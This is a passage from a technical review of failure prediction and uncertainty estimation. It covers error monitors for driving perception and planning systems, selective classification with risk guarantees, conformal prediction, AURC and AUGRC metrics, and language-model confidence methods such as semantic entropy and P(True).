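Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, trained a small network to predict whether a camera-based detector had missed at least one vehicle or person. The network used features from four of the detector's layers and learned how much weight to give each layer. Its AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.91 across two detectors and two driving datasets, compared with 0.70 to 0.85 for a monitor that used only the detectors' confidence scores. On the larger and more varied dataset, the internal features improved AUROC by less than 0.02.

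Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, studied a detector that uses LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. A frame counted as a failure if the detector missed any road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead of the car. The detector's highest confidence score in a frame predicted failures worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.436. This is probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, so at least one of them gets a high score.

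The monitor developed by Yatbaz and colleagues summarises the detector's activations with simple statistics, such as the mean and the maximum, and tracks them over four frames. Using four frames gave an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a single frame. When set to catch 95% of the failures, the monitor also flags 76% of the good frames. The test data contained 918 failures in 6,019 frames, so at this setting it would flag about 4,700 frames, and more than 80% of its alarms would be false. They present it as an extra signal that takes little compute, not as a safety mechanism on its own.

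Another version of the monitor, which predicted misses 1.5 seconds in advance, had an AUROC of 0.687, almost the same as the 0.692 of a matching version for the current frame. But a detector that misses an object now may still be missing it 1.5 seconds later, so some of these predictions may only be detecting failures that have already begun.

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) studied only cases where a detector misses people. Their monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model that provides information the detector lacks. It turns each set of features into a list of 64 numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. Training makes the two arrows point in similar directions when the detector finds everyone in the image, and in different directions when it misses someone. The monitor uses the angle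 between the arrows as its failure score.

On ordinary photographs, the monitor's AUROC was 0.929. Its threshold was meant to reject 5% of the images in which the detector found everyone. The detector found 84.5% of the people in the accepted images, compared with 64.3% of the people in all images. The monitor does not find anyone the detector missed, so the increase comes from excluding the people in rejected images.

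Most of the gain seems to come from combining the two sources. An ordinary classifier using the same combined features reached 83.7%, close to the result with the angle, while classifiers using only DINO's features reached 69.1%. Methods that flag unusual images did little better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.54, because the detector often misses people in ordinary photographs. The monitor's AUROC fell to 0.80 on cartoons, sketches and other unfamiliar kinds of image.

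### Do internal features add anything?

A monitor that works well with internal features might work just as well without them. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested this on two driving systems.

LaneSegNet draws a map of nearby lanes from camera images. Advani and colleagues counted a frame as a failure if the predicted lanes that were matched to real ones were off by more than 0.5 metres on average. A probe on the model's internal features predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.780. Another monitor received only the finished lane map, summarised in 167 numbers such as the lanes' confidence scores, lengths and curvature, and reached 0.825.

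They then gave one monitor both internal features and outputs, which tests more directly whether internal features add anything. Its AUROC was 0.811, or 0.014 lower than with outputs alone. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.035 to 0.008, so there was no clear change. Averaged over five training runs, the difference was +0.006, and the interval again included zero. Training separate monitors and combining their scores gave a difference of +0.007, also not a clear change. When this combined monitor rejected the 20% of frames it rated riskiest, 32.8% of the remaining frames were failures, compared with 32.9% for the monitor that used only outputs.

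The probe did worse even though LaneSegNet computes its lane map from its internal features. The probe received a compressed summary of those features and had to learn from a limited number of examples which parts mattered, while the finished map already contains the relevant information in a simple form.

The second system, VAD, plans a car's path for the next three seconds. A plan counted as a failure if it was, on average, more than 2 metres from the path an expert driver took. A probe on VAD's internal planning features predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.868. A monitor that used only 24 numbers, describing the driving command, the car's own motion and the planned path, reached 0.924. Combining the two gave 0.917, so the internal features again brought no detectable improvement.

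Advani and colleagues also tried a definition of failure that included collisions. The probe scored 0.844, compared with 0.753 for a monitor given the car's motion and command, and 0.815 for one given the planned path and command. A monitor given all three inputs beat the probe, with 0.900. If the probe had been compared with only one of the weaker monitors, internal access would have appeared to help.

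One can object that the planning result is circular. The label is the distance between the planned path and the expert's path. The output monitor receives the planned path as input, and it may be able to estimate much of the expert's path from the car's current speed and direction.

To meet this objection, the team added two kinds of failure that depend on both the planned path and information the output monitor does not receive directly. In one, the planned path comes within a metre of another vehicle or a pedestrian, which depends on where those road users go. In the other, the planned path touches the edge of the road at a moment when the expert's path does not, which depends on the map. VAD's internal features come from images of the scene, so one would expect them to help predict these failures.

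| Failure | Internal features | Outputs and car's state | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes more than 0.5 m off | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| Plan more than 2 m from expert's path | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Plan more than 1 m off to the side | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final direction more than 10° off | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Within 1 m of another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |
| Touches the edge of the road | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

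*AUROC of monitors with different inputs, from Advani and colleagues. The lane monitor in the first row used outputs only.*

Internal features brought no clear gain here either, so circularity is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. However, the result for other road users is weak evidence because neither monitor predicted those failures well.

The high scores for direction errors are also misleading because these errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns. The driving command alone, which indicates whether the car is about to turn, predicts them with a score of 0.795. On sharply curved paths, every monitor performed close to chance. The monitors had mostly learned to recognise turns, so scoring them on straight roads and turns together inflated their results.

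The audit covers two models and fairly simple probes, and it uses recorded drives, so VAD's plans never moved the car. Its measure of lane errors also ignores lanes that are missing or invented. The result may not carry over to missed pedestrians, who leave less trace in a detector's output. Still, the three studies of missed objects compared their monitors with confidence scores or tests for unusual images, not with a full summary of the detector's output, such as the number, size and overlap of its boxes. A detector has more chances to miss someone in a crowded scene, and a count of boxes might capture part of that effect.

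### Where the training errors come from

An error predictor needs failures to learn from, but a good model produces few. They are especially scarce on the model's own training data, which it may have learned almost perfectly. Its errors on held-out data are more representative, but there are usually fewer held-out examples.

Corbière and colleagues compared training ConfidNet on the classifier's training set with training it on held-out data. For the small digit-reading network, using a held-out tenth of the data lowered the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.573 to 0.334. The classifier was over 97% accurate on both sets, so the smaller held-out set contained few errors. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the classifier was right on 96% of its training images but only 66% of held-out ones. That held-out set contained many errors, and training on it gave a slightly larger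 area, 0.739 against 0.737.

The monitors for missed people also differ in where their error labels come from. Keser and Knoll froze their detectors and took the labels from held-out images. Zimmermann and colleagues took them from the detector's own training images, which are plentiful, but a detector may behave differently on images it was trained on.

When failures are rare, a more detailed training target can help. On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet scored 0.499 when it learned to predict the probability of the true class, and 0.480 when it learned only whether the answer was right. A correct answer that was nearly wrong has a low target, so it carries some information about what makes an image difficult.

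Developers can also give rare failures more weight in training. Only 13.5% of Yatbaz and colleagues' training frames contained a missed object, so they showed the monitor those frames more often and used a training loss that concentrates on hard examples. Without these steps, a predictor can look accurate while hardly ever raising an alarm. But extra weight does not add new kinds of failure to the data. It also tends to raise the predictor's scores, so developers should recalibrate the scores before treating them as probabilities.

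*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) addressed the shortage of failure examples by training an error predictor in two stages. The wheeled robot in the study seldom crashed or got stuck, but its depth estimates were often wrong. The first stage was a network that learned to find small image patches where the depth estimate would be wrong, using labels generated automatically from a depth camera. The second stage received only the patches the first had flagged and learned which of them led to navigation failures, using data from the moments just before a human operator had to step in.

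In its training environment, a single network that predicted navigation failures directly from whole images did about as well as the two-stage predictor built by Rabiee and colleagues, but it did much worse in a new environment. They argue that with so few failures to learn from, such a network learns the details of particular places. In a new simulated environment, their two-stage predictor identified more than 70% of the failures that ended a task and more than 70% of those an operator could fix.

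The robot's planner used these predictions to choose safer routes. In simulation, it completed 97 of 100 tasks, compared with 83 for a planner that learned only from its own past failures at each location. On one floor of a real building, it completed all 20 tasks, compared with 16 for the other planner. The other planner has to fail at a location before it can learn to avoid it, while the error predictor can recognise a troublesome surface, such as a blank wall, from having seen similar ones elsewhere.

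*Learning a metacognition for object perception* (Berke, Belledonne and Jara-Ettinger, 2020) describes a way to estimate a detector's error rates without a reference sensor to label the errors. The method assumes that objects do not appear and vanish between views of the same scene, so if a detector reports a cone in all three views and a sphere in only one, the sphere is probably a false detection. From many such scenes, the method estimates how often the detector misses each kind of object or reports one that isn't there. In tests on simulated vision systems, it then identified the objects in a scene correctly 85.6% of the time, compared with 80.3% for a majority vote over the views. However, the method treats errors in different views as independent, so if a detector missed the same cyclist from every angle, the method would miss the cyclist too.

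## Confidence scores and the option to abstain

Training a separate error predictor takes labelled failures, which may be scarce. An alternative is to compute a confidence score from the classifier's own outputs and abstain when the score is below a threshold. The classifier, score and threshold together are called a selective classifier. Only the threshold needs fitting, so a few hundred or a few thousand labelled cases can be enough.

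### When abstaining is cheaper than answering

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should abstain if the costs are known. Suppose a wrong answer costs $L$, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs $c$, for example because a human has to look at the case. If the answer is right with probability $p$, answering costs $(1-p)L$ on average, while abstaining always costs $c$. Chow's rule is to answer when

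$$(1-p)L < c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

If an error costs 100 dollars and a review costs 20, the system should answer only when its probability of being right is above a threshold of 0.8. An answer with a 90% chance of being right has an expected cost of 10 dollars, so the system should give it. At 70%, the expected cost is 30 dollars, so a review is cheaper. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system doesn't need the exact probability. In this example, it should answer whether the true value is 0.88 or 0.96.

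It can be hard to choose a penalty for abstaining, as when an autopilot hands control back to the driver, an example from *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017). A developer can instead set a maximum risk or a minimum coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, proved that the best strategy has the same form whether the developer sets a penalty, a risk limit or a coverage requirement. The system answers when the chance of error is below a cut-off and abstains when it is above. At the cut-off, it may have to answer a random share of cases. Abstention therefore needs only a ranking of the cases by their chance of error.

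The cut-off depends on the goal, however. Suppose half of all cases have a 1% chance of error and the other half 13%. If an error costs 20 times as much as abstaining, a system following Chow's rule answers only the easy half, because 13% is above the cut-off of 1/20, or 5%. But if the goal is a selective risk of at most 5%, the best strategy is to answer all the easy cases and a random half of the hard ones. Out of 100 cases, the system then answers 75 and makes 3.75 errors on average, which is exactly 5%. So an individual answer can have a 13% chance of being wrong even though the system meets its 5% target.

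### Computing a score

A neural classifier ends by computing one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The most common confidence score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the largest probability the model assigns to any class. Another is the entropy of the class probabilities, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where a low value means high confidence. A third, the maximum logit, skips the softmax step. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) proposes scores based on the margin, which in its simplest form is the gap between the two largest logits.

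| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Entropy | Maximum logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 2 | 1 |
| 12, 11, 10 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 12 | 1 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 4 | 2 |

Adding 10 to every logit raises only the maximum logit. Doubling the logits changes all four scores.

Other scores need several predictions for the same input. A deep ensemble is a group of networks, often five, that developers train from different random starting points. Dropout takes less computation and uses a single network, switching off a random share of its units. Developers normally use dropout only during training, but if they leave it on, the network gives a slightly different output each time it processes the same image. With either method, developers can average the softmax probabilities across the predictions and use the largest average as the score, or measure how much the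 predictions differ.

The average of several runs and the disagreement between them measure different things. If the average for a yes/no question is 50% for each answer, every run may have given 50%, or half the runs may have been certain of "yes" and half certain of "no". The entropy of the average is 0.69 in both cases. Mutual information, a common measure of disagreement, subtracts the average entropy of the single runs from the entropy of the average, so it is 0 if every run gave 50% and 0.69 if the runs were certain but split. A system that abstains only on disagreement would therefore answer when every run gave 50%, although its answer would be no better than a random guess.

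Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the maximum softmax probability with the variance of the top class's output across repeated runs with dropout. The two did about equally well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, when the model answered for 60% of the images and abstained on the rest, its error rate was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with the dropout score.

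Adding signals to a confidence score does not always improve it. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) tested five scores on one CIFAR-10 classifier that was right on 92.9% of test images. The maximum softmax probability and entropy both had an AUROC of 0.923 for detecting errors. The distance between an image's internal features and the average for its predicted class had an AUROC of 0.822. A logistic regression on all three signals reached 0.881, worse than softmax or entropy alone. The experiment used one training run and a deliberately simple distance measure, so a better measure might still help.

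### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Suppose a developer sets a threshold in advance and tries it on held-out cases with known answers. The classifier answers 500 of them and makes 10 errors. The observed selective risk is 2%, but the true rate could be higher if the sample was lucky. To find an upper bound, one asks how high the true rate $b$ could be before a result this good becomes implausible:

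$$\sum_{j=0}^{10} \binom{500}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{500-j} = 0.05$$

The left side is the probability of 10 or fewer errors in 500 cases. The solution is about 3.4%, so the developer can state with 95% confidence that the selective risk is at most 3.4%.

This calculation assumes the developer tests only one threshold. A developer who tries many and keeps the best is likely to pick one that had few errors by luck. Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so with 13 thresholds the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 65%. The standard correction divides the allowed 5% by the number of thresholds. With 13 thresholds, this raises the bound for 10 errors in 500 from 3.4% to about 4.3%.

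Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure automates the search. The developer chooses a target risk and an allowed chance of failure, $\delta$. The procedure sorts $m$ labelled cases by confidence and starts with a threshold in the middle. It counts the errors above the threshold and computes the upper bound. If the bound is below the target, it tries a lower threshold to answer more cases, and otherwise it tries a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so the search takes about $\log_2 m$ steps, or 13 for 5,000 cases, and each step uses $\delta$ divided by the number of steps. (The proof treats each threshold as fixed in advance, although the search uses the labels to decide where to look next. Gogulapati avoids this problem by fixing all the candidate thresholds before looking at any calibration labels.)

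With $\delta$ set to 0.1%, the procedure gave these results on separate test images:

| Images | Coverage, 2% target | Actual risk | Coverage, 5% target | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 1.5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.3% | 1.9% | 44.5% | 4.1% |
| ImageNet | 25.9% | 1.6% | 48.8% | 4.7% |

The guarantee holds even if the confidence score is poor, but a poor score lowers coverage or leaves the bound above the target. The guarantee requires the labelled and future cases to be independent draws from the same distribution, so it can fail when the inputs change.

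Strict guarantees also need a lot of labelled data. Even with no errors, it takes 299 answered cases to show with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 1%. After correcting for 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, Gogulapati needed at least 171 answered cases without an error to certify a 5% risk. With 250 calibration images, Gogulapati could not certify the 5% target for either the distance score or the three-signal combination. With 1,000 images, Gogulapati certified it for entropy, and the model answered 84.8% of the test images with an actual risk of 2.05%. The actual risk was far below the target because the bound allows for the possibility that the calibration sample has unusually few errors.

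### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of abstaining. The user chooses how often the set should contain the true answer, say 90% of the time.

The simplest version takes 99 held-out cases and records, for each, 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. The 90th smallest value becomes the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, the set for a new image contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. An image with probabilities of 0.65 for "cat", 0.30 for "dog" and 0.05 for "fox" gets the set {cat, dog}, and one with 0.97 for "cat" gets {cat}.

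This works because the new case is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks when added to the 99. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 least surprising, in which case the set contains its true class. The only assumption required is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally probable. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) use it as their basic assumption in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*.

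The 90% is an average over cases and over calibration samples. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which the sets contain the right diagnosis for 92% of white patients but only 62% of black patients. If 95% of patients are white, the overall rate is still above 90%. In the paper's experiment with skin photographs, the sets contained the right diagnosis more often than guaranteed for ordinary moles and less often for melanoma. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that a guarantee for every individual input is impossible without further assumptions, unless the set always contains every class.

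Mehrtens and colleagues also warn against accepting an answer because its set contains only one class. In a yes/no task, a system could return both answers in 90% of cases and a single wrong answer in the other 10%. Its sets would contain the truth 90% of the time, but every single answer would be wrong. In general, *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) shows that the error rate of single answers in a yes/no task is

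$$\frac{\varepsilon - P(\text{empty set})}{P(\text{single answer})}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the chance that a set misses the truth. With $\varepsilon$ at 10% and no empty sets, the error rate of single answers is 11% if the system gives one in 90% of cases, and 20% if it does so in half of them.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee does limit the error rate of single answers, but again only on average. In the earlier example with a 5% target, some answers had a 13% chance of being wrong.

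*Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) compared conformal sets with selective prediction on a system that identifies the intent of a user's request. Conformal sets contained the right intent for 90.4% of requests, with an average of 1.67 candidates per set. Selective prediction gave a single answer to 94.0% of requests, with a guaranteed risk of 6.3%. On a task with 20 classes and a target of 80%, the conformal sets averaged 4.77 classes. Such a set may help a doctor who wants a list of diagnoses to rule out, but it is less useful to a program that needs one answer. The method in *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) combines the two approaches by first deciding which cases to accept and then returning a set for each of them.

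### The risk-coverage curve

A guarantee applies to one threshold, so researchers compare scores over all thresholds with a risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage. At low coverage, the system answers only its most confident cases. At full coverage it answers everything, so the curve ends at the classifier's overall error rate. If the classifier is right 90% of the time and the score ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, the curve stays at zero up to 90% coverage and then climbs to 10%. With random scores, it is roughly flat at 10%.

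The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, is the curve's average height, and lower is better. For $N$ cases, it is the mean of the selective risks for the most confident case, the two most confident cases, and so on up to all $N$. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the expected selective risk if someone picks the coverage at random.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, showed that this average gives far too much weight to a few confident errors. If the most confident answer is wrong, the selective risk starts at 100%, then falls to 50%, 33% and so on as correct answers follow. An error further down the ranking has much less effect. Among 20 cases, moving an error from first to second place improves the AURC ten times as much as moving one from tenth to eleventh, although each move corrects the order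 of just one pair of answers.

As a result, a system can be worse in both accuracy and ranking and still have a better AURC. Here are two made-up systems with 20 answers each:

| | Errors at ranks 1, 19 and 20 | Errors at ranks 11 to 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 80% |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.058 | 0.085 |

The last row is Traub and colleagues' remedy, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. At each threshold, it divides the number of errors among the answered cases by the number of all cases, not just the answered ones. A confident error then adds $1/N$ at every threshold that lets it through, however few other cases the system has answered. AUGRC is the average share of cases that are wrong and slip past the threshold. For a large sample,

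$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

where $a$ is accuracy. Better accuracy or better ranking, with the other fixed, always lowers it.

The choice of measure affects how confidence scores compare. On CIFAR-10, a dropout score did better on AURC than a rival system with higher accuracy and better ranking. A handful of confident errors, out of 446 in total, accounted for the rival's poor result, and many of the most confident errors were on ambiguous or mislabelled images. Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six datasets, and switching to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. Selective risk is still the right measure for a user who has already chosen a threshold. Some newer work reports both AURC and AUGRC, including *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026).

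No score beat the maximum softmax probability on every test. These are AUGRC values for some of the scores, as percentages, on test images similar to the training images:

| Score | Wildlife photographs | Tumour tissue | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 4.80 | 0.81 | 5.46 |
| The same, averaged over dropout runs | 4.28 | 0.56 | 5.31 |
| Mutual information over dropout runs | 4.37 | 0.61 | 5.94 |
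| ConfidNet | 8.20 | 0.44 | 5.75 |

Averaging over dropout runs helped on all three and worked better than measuring disagreement. ConfidNet, the small trained network from the previous section, was best on tumour tissue and much worse than the others on wildlife.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* measured how far real systems fall short of a perfect ranking. On CIFAR-100, an ensemble of five networks narrowed the gap most. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant to improve calibration, barely changed it. With more than two classes, scaling can change how cases rank by confidence, though this usually has little effect overall. For example, one image might have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 for two classes, and another 0.83 for one class with the rest spread evenly over five more. Halving the logits lowers the top probabilities from 0.60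 and 0.83 to 0.55 and 0.50, which reverses their order. The study measured the gap with a variant of AURC, which also gives confident errors extra weight and still depends partly on accuracy, so some of the ensemble's advantage may come from higher accuracy.

A low error limit can mean that a system answers very few questions. *SIEVES* (2026) reports results for a model that answers questions about images and is right 65.6% of the time. When at most 20% of the answers it gave could be wrong, ranking answers by the model's own log-probabilities let it answer 3.9% of the questions, while a separately trained selector let it answer 44.2%. With a limit of 5%, even the selector let it answer only 1.8%.

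## Token probabilities, repeated samples and self-evaluation in language models

An image classifier gives each possible answer one probability. A language model gives probabilities only to the next token, and most answers are many tokens long. To score an answer $s$ to a prompt $x$, one multiplies the probabilities of its $N$ tokens or, equivalently, adds their logarithms:

$$\log P(s \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

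Here $s_i$ is the $i$-th token and $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it.

Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability that the model writes exactly that text, not the probability that the text is right. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 30% of the time and "The capital of France is Paris" 25% of the time. No single wording has a probability above 40%, but the model gives the same answer 95% of the time.

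Length also matters. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a 50-token answer has one of 0.005. The usual correction, length normalization, replaces the sum with an average:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Length normalization divides an answer's total log-probability by its number of tokens, so a long answer and a short one with the same average get the same score. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that this correction has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification. Newer results are mixed. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, tested five models on three sets of factual questions and found that normalization raised AUROC in 12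 of the 15 cases. But on competition maths problems, *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) found that averaging a related score, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, over a solution instead of adding it up lowered AUROC by 0.11 to 0.48. One likely reason is that harder problems need longer solutions, so dividing by length removes a useful sign of difficulty.

### Grouping answers by meaning

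Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning rather than wording. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced it, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it into a detector for what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the model could give a different answer if sampled again.

The method starts by sampling several answers to the same question. The researchers sampled ten at a temperature of 1, where the model picks each token roughly according to its own probabilities. They also generated one answer at a temperature of 0.1, where the model nearly always picks the most likely token, and graded that answer as right or wrong.

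A second model then sorts the ten samples into groups. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question, as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" do. The program compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.

The last step computes the entropy over the groups:

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

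where $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability of group $c$. In the main version, this is the sum of the length-normalized probabilities of the group's answers, rescaled so that all groups add up to 1. A simpler version uses each group's share of the samples. It needs no token probabilities and performed about as well.

One of Farquhar and colleagues' examples is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, where a model sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Suppose seven of ten samples name the right variant, two name the wrong one and one names a different protein. By the simpler version, the semantic entropy is

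$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80.$$

The entropy of ten answers grouped by meaning would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Entropy computed over the exact texts would be 2.30 if all ten were worded differently, even if they meant the same thing.

The score applies to the question as a whole, so it is 0.80 whether the graded answer names the right variant or the wrong one. It can also rank questions differently than the share of samples that give the most common answer. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 0.69, which is lower than 0.80, even though each answer has only 50% of the samples and the leading answer here has 70%.

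Errors in the grouping cause false alarms. In one example, a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, web searches and simple maths. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790 for predicting wrong answers. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning reached 0.691, and a classifier trained on the model's hidden states reached 0.687.

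Results vary more in newer tests. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.70 in one setting but 0.46 in another, where nearly all the answers were wrong. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025), whose tests include GPT-5.2, found that no family of methods was best at both ranking and calibration.

A model's answers can vary even when it is likely to succeed. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that the entropy of sampled programs became a worse predictor of failure as models grew, because larger models wrote many different programs that all worked. Grouping the programs by meaning helps only if the model used for grouping can detect when two programs do the same thing.

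### Does 70% agreement mean a 70% chance of being right?

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers per question and used the share that matched the most common answer as the model's confidence score. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of maths problems, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered directly, with little difference between small and large ones.

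Their explanation resembles Kalai and colleagues' argument that pretraining should make every simple improvement to a model. Suppose that on questions where 70% of the samples agree, the common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model would then improve by lowering that answer's probability in all its wordings. But the model produces one token at a time, so it can make this adjustment only if it can estimate, before the first token, how likely it is to give each answer.

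That condition often fails when a model reasons step by step, because the final answer depends on steps it has not yet written. On school maths problems, base models that reasoned this way were underconfident. The most common answer was almost always right, even when its share of the samples was well below 100%. Models further trained to follow instructions were often overconfident, so a developer should check the agreement among their samples against known outcomes before treating it as a probability.

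### Errors that appear in every sample

Agreement between samples cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's main answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They counted such errors on trivia and science questions for nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their total.

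They then measured how well three scores separated each kind of error from correct answers, using four models and both sets of questions:

| Score | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| The model's judgement of its own answer, P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

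Semantic entropy can do worse than guessing at detecting self-consistent errors, because these errors have entropy close to zero by definition, while correct answers sometimes vary a little.

How common such errors are depends on the model, the questions and the definition. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, about 12% of hallucinations on one set of questions were identical in all ten samples. *HACK* (2025) covers only hallucinations on questions where the model had the knowledge to answer correctly. Models produced between 9% and 43% of these hallucinations with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

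More samples help with some of these cases. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, ten samples will all agree 60% of the time, but 50 samples will all agree only 8% of the time. More samples do not help if the model gives the wrong answer every time, as it may when it has learned a popular misconception. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58.

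A second model may catch some of these errors. Tan and colleagues reported that when a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made a self-consistent error, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed two methods that use the model itself to predict its failures. They worked mainly with base models of 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters.

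In the first method, P(True), the model first answers a question. A second prompt repeats the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The score is the probability the model assigns to the token for "true", so the model doesn't have to state its confidence in words. Unlike the probability of the whole answer, this score isn't split among different wordings of the same answer.

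They tested P(True) on trivia, arithmetic, school maths, programming and predicting the last word of a passage. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones, and larger models generally did better. But without worked examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Adding twenty examples improved calibration much more than it improved the separation between right and wrong answers. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them helped on short answers, but less on maths solutions and programs.

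Models of every size also graded smaller models' answers more accurately than their own, perhaps because a model's own mistakes tend to be ones it rates as plausible.

Kapikiran and colleagues repeated the test on newer models. Each cell below gives the AUROC of P(True), followed by that of length-normalized sequence probability.

| Model | Common misconceptions | Academic subjects | Medical exams |
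|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 / 0.53 | 0.62 / 0.59 | 0.64 / 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.51 / 0.69 | 0.51 / 0.65 | 0.50 / 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.73 / 0.64 | 0.66 / 0.60 | 0.67 / 0.69 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.67 / 0.70 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.65 / 0.70 |

The improvement with size did not reappear. GPT-4.1 answered about twice as many medical questions correctly as Ministral, which has only 3 billion parameters, but its P(True) scores ranked its answers no better. For GPT-OSS-120B, P(True) was no better than guessing, although its sequence probabilities were informative. On the medical questions, sequence probability did better for all five models. (The comparison is not exact, because P(True) judged a single answer while the other method picked the most probable of four samples. The P(True) prompt also asked whether the answer was "factual,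 informative, unbiased, and safe", which is a broader question than whether it is true.)

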